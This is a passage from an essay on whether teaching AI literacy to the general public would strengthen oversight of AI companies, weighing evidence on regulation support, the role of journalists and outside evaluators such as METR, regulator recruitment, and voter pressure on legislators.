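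Both studies tested short texts rather than courses, and neither measured support for specific rules on AI companies. Together with the survey results, they suggest that broad teaching is unlikely to do much to change support for regulation, which is already high in much of the world. Most supporters lack a view on which rules would work, and lessons could more plausibly provide that. For example, a voter who knows that a company can redact an outside evaluation might ask whether a law gives the evaluator a right to publish, instead of being satisfied with almost any law called "regulation".

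### The case for teaching everyone

The best argument for broad AI literacy is that the journalists, auditors, campaigners and committee chairs who will do most of the scrutiny get their influence from the reaction they can expect from the public. They have little power of their own over a company worth hundreds of billions.

Outside evaluators and journalists first need an audience. METR was able to tell readers that most of its best evidence had been redacted. That disclosure helps only if enough people understand that an assessment with hidden evidence deserves less confidence than one others can check. If nobody understands this, a company loses nothing by redacting everything, and the next company will have less reason to let evaluators in. Newspapers will also assign fewer reporters to AI safety if their readers skip those stories.

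Intermediaries also need recruits. The AI Office had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If a country taught AI to 700,000 pupils a year and the lessons led one in a thousand of them to work for a regulator, a newspaper or a campaign group, that would produce 700 recruits a year. A targeted scholarship would probably produce them more cheaply, but it would attract pupils who already know that such jobs exist, many of them from well-connected families. General lessons could reach a girl whose parents clean offices and whose family has had more benefits decisions go against it than most.

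Public oversight also depends on voters. A parliamentary committee can complain publicly when a company refuses its requests, but only a legislature can create a duty to disclose, and legislators spend their time on what might lose them seats. AI literacy can also help the public scrutinise the experts who are meant to protect it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* warns that even where some experts remain, most of the people a system affects may be unable to get an explanation or have a mistake put right. Experts can also grow close to the companies they study, especially when they depend on them for access, data or later employment. Some outsiders must therefore be able to ask what an evaluator saw, who could delete parts of the report, and who pays the evaluator's salary.

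Sceptics can answer that the Dutch scandal brought down a government without any AI lessons, because anyone could understand that the state had ruined innocent families. Moral outrage is easier to arouse than literacy is to teach, and more powerful. But it needs victims people can recognise, and it came years too late for many of those parents. Outrage will not work for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, so oversight of frontier AI would need a public that cares about an evaluator's warning. There is no direct evidence that compulsory lessons produce such a public, and civics research suggests that any effect on political behaviour would be small. A small effect could still matter, because a few thousand persistent constituents can be enough to keep a committee interested in an assessment that a company would prefer it to forget.
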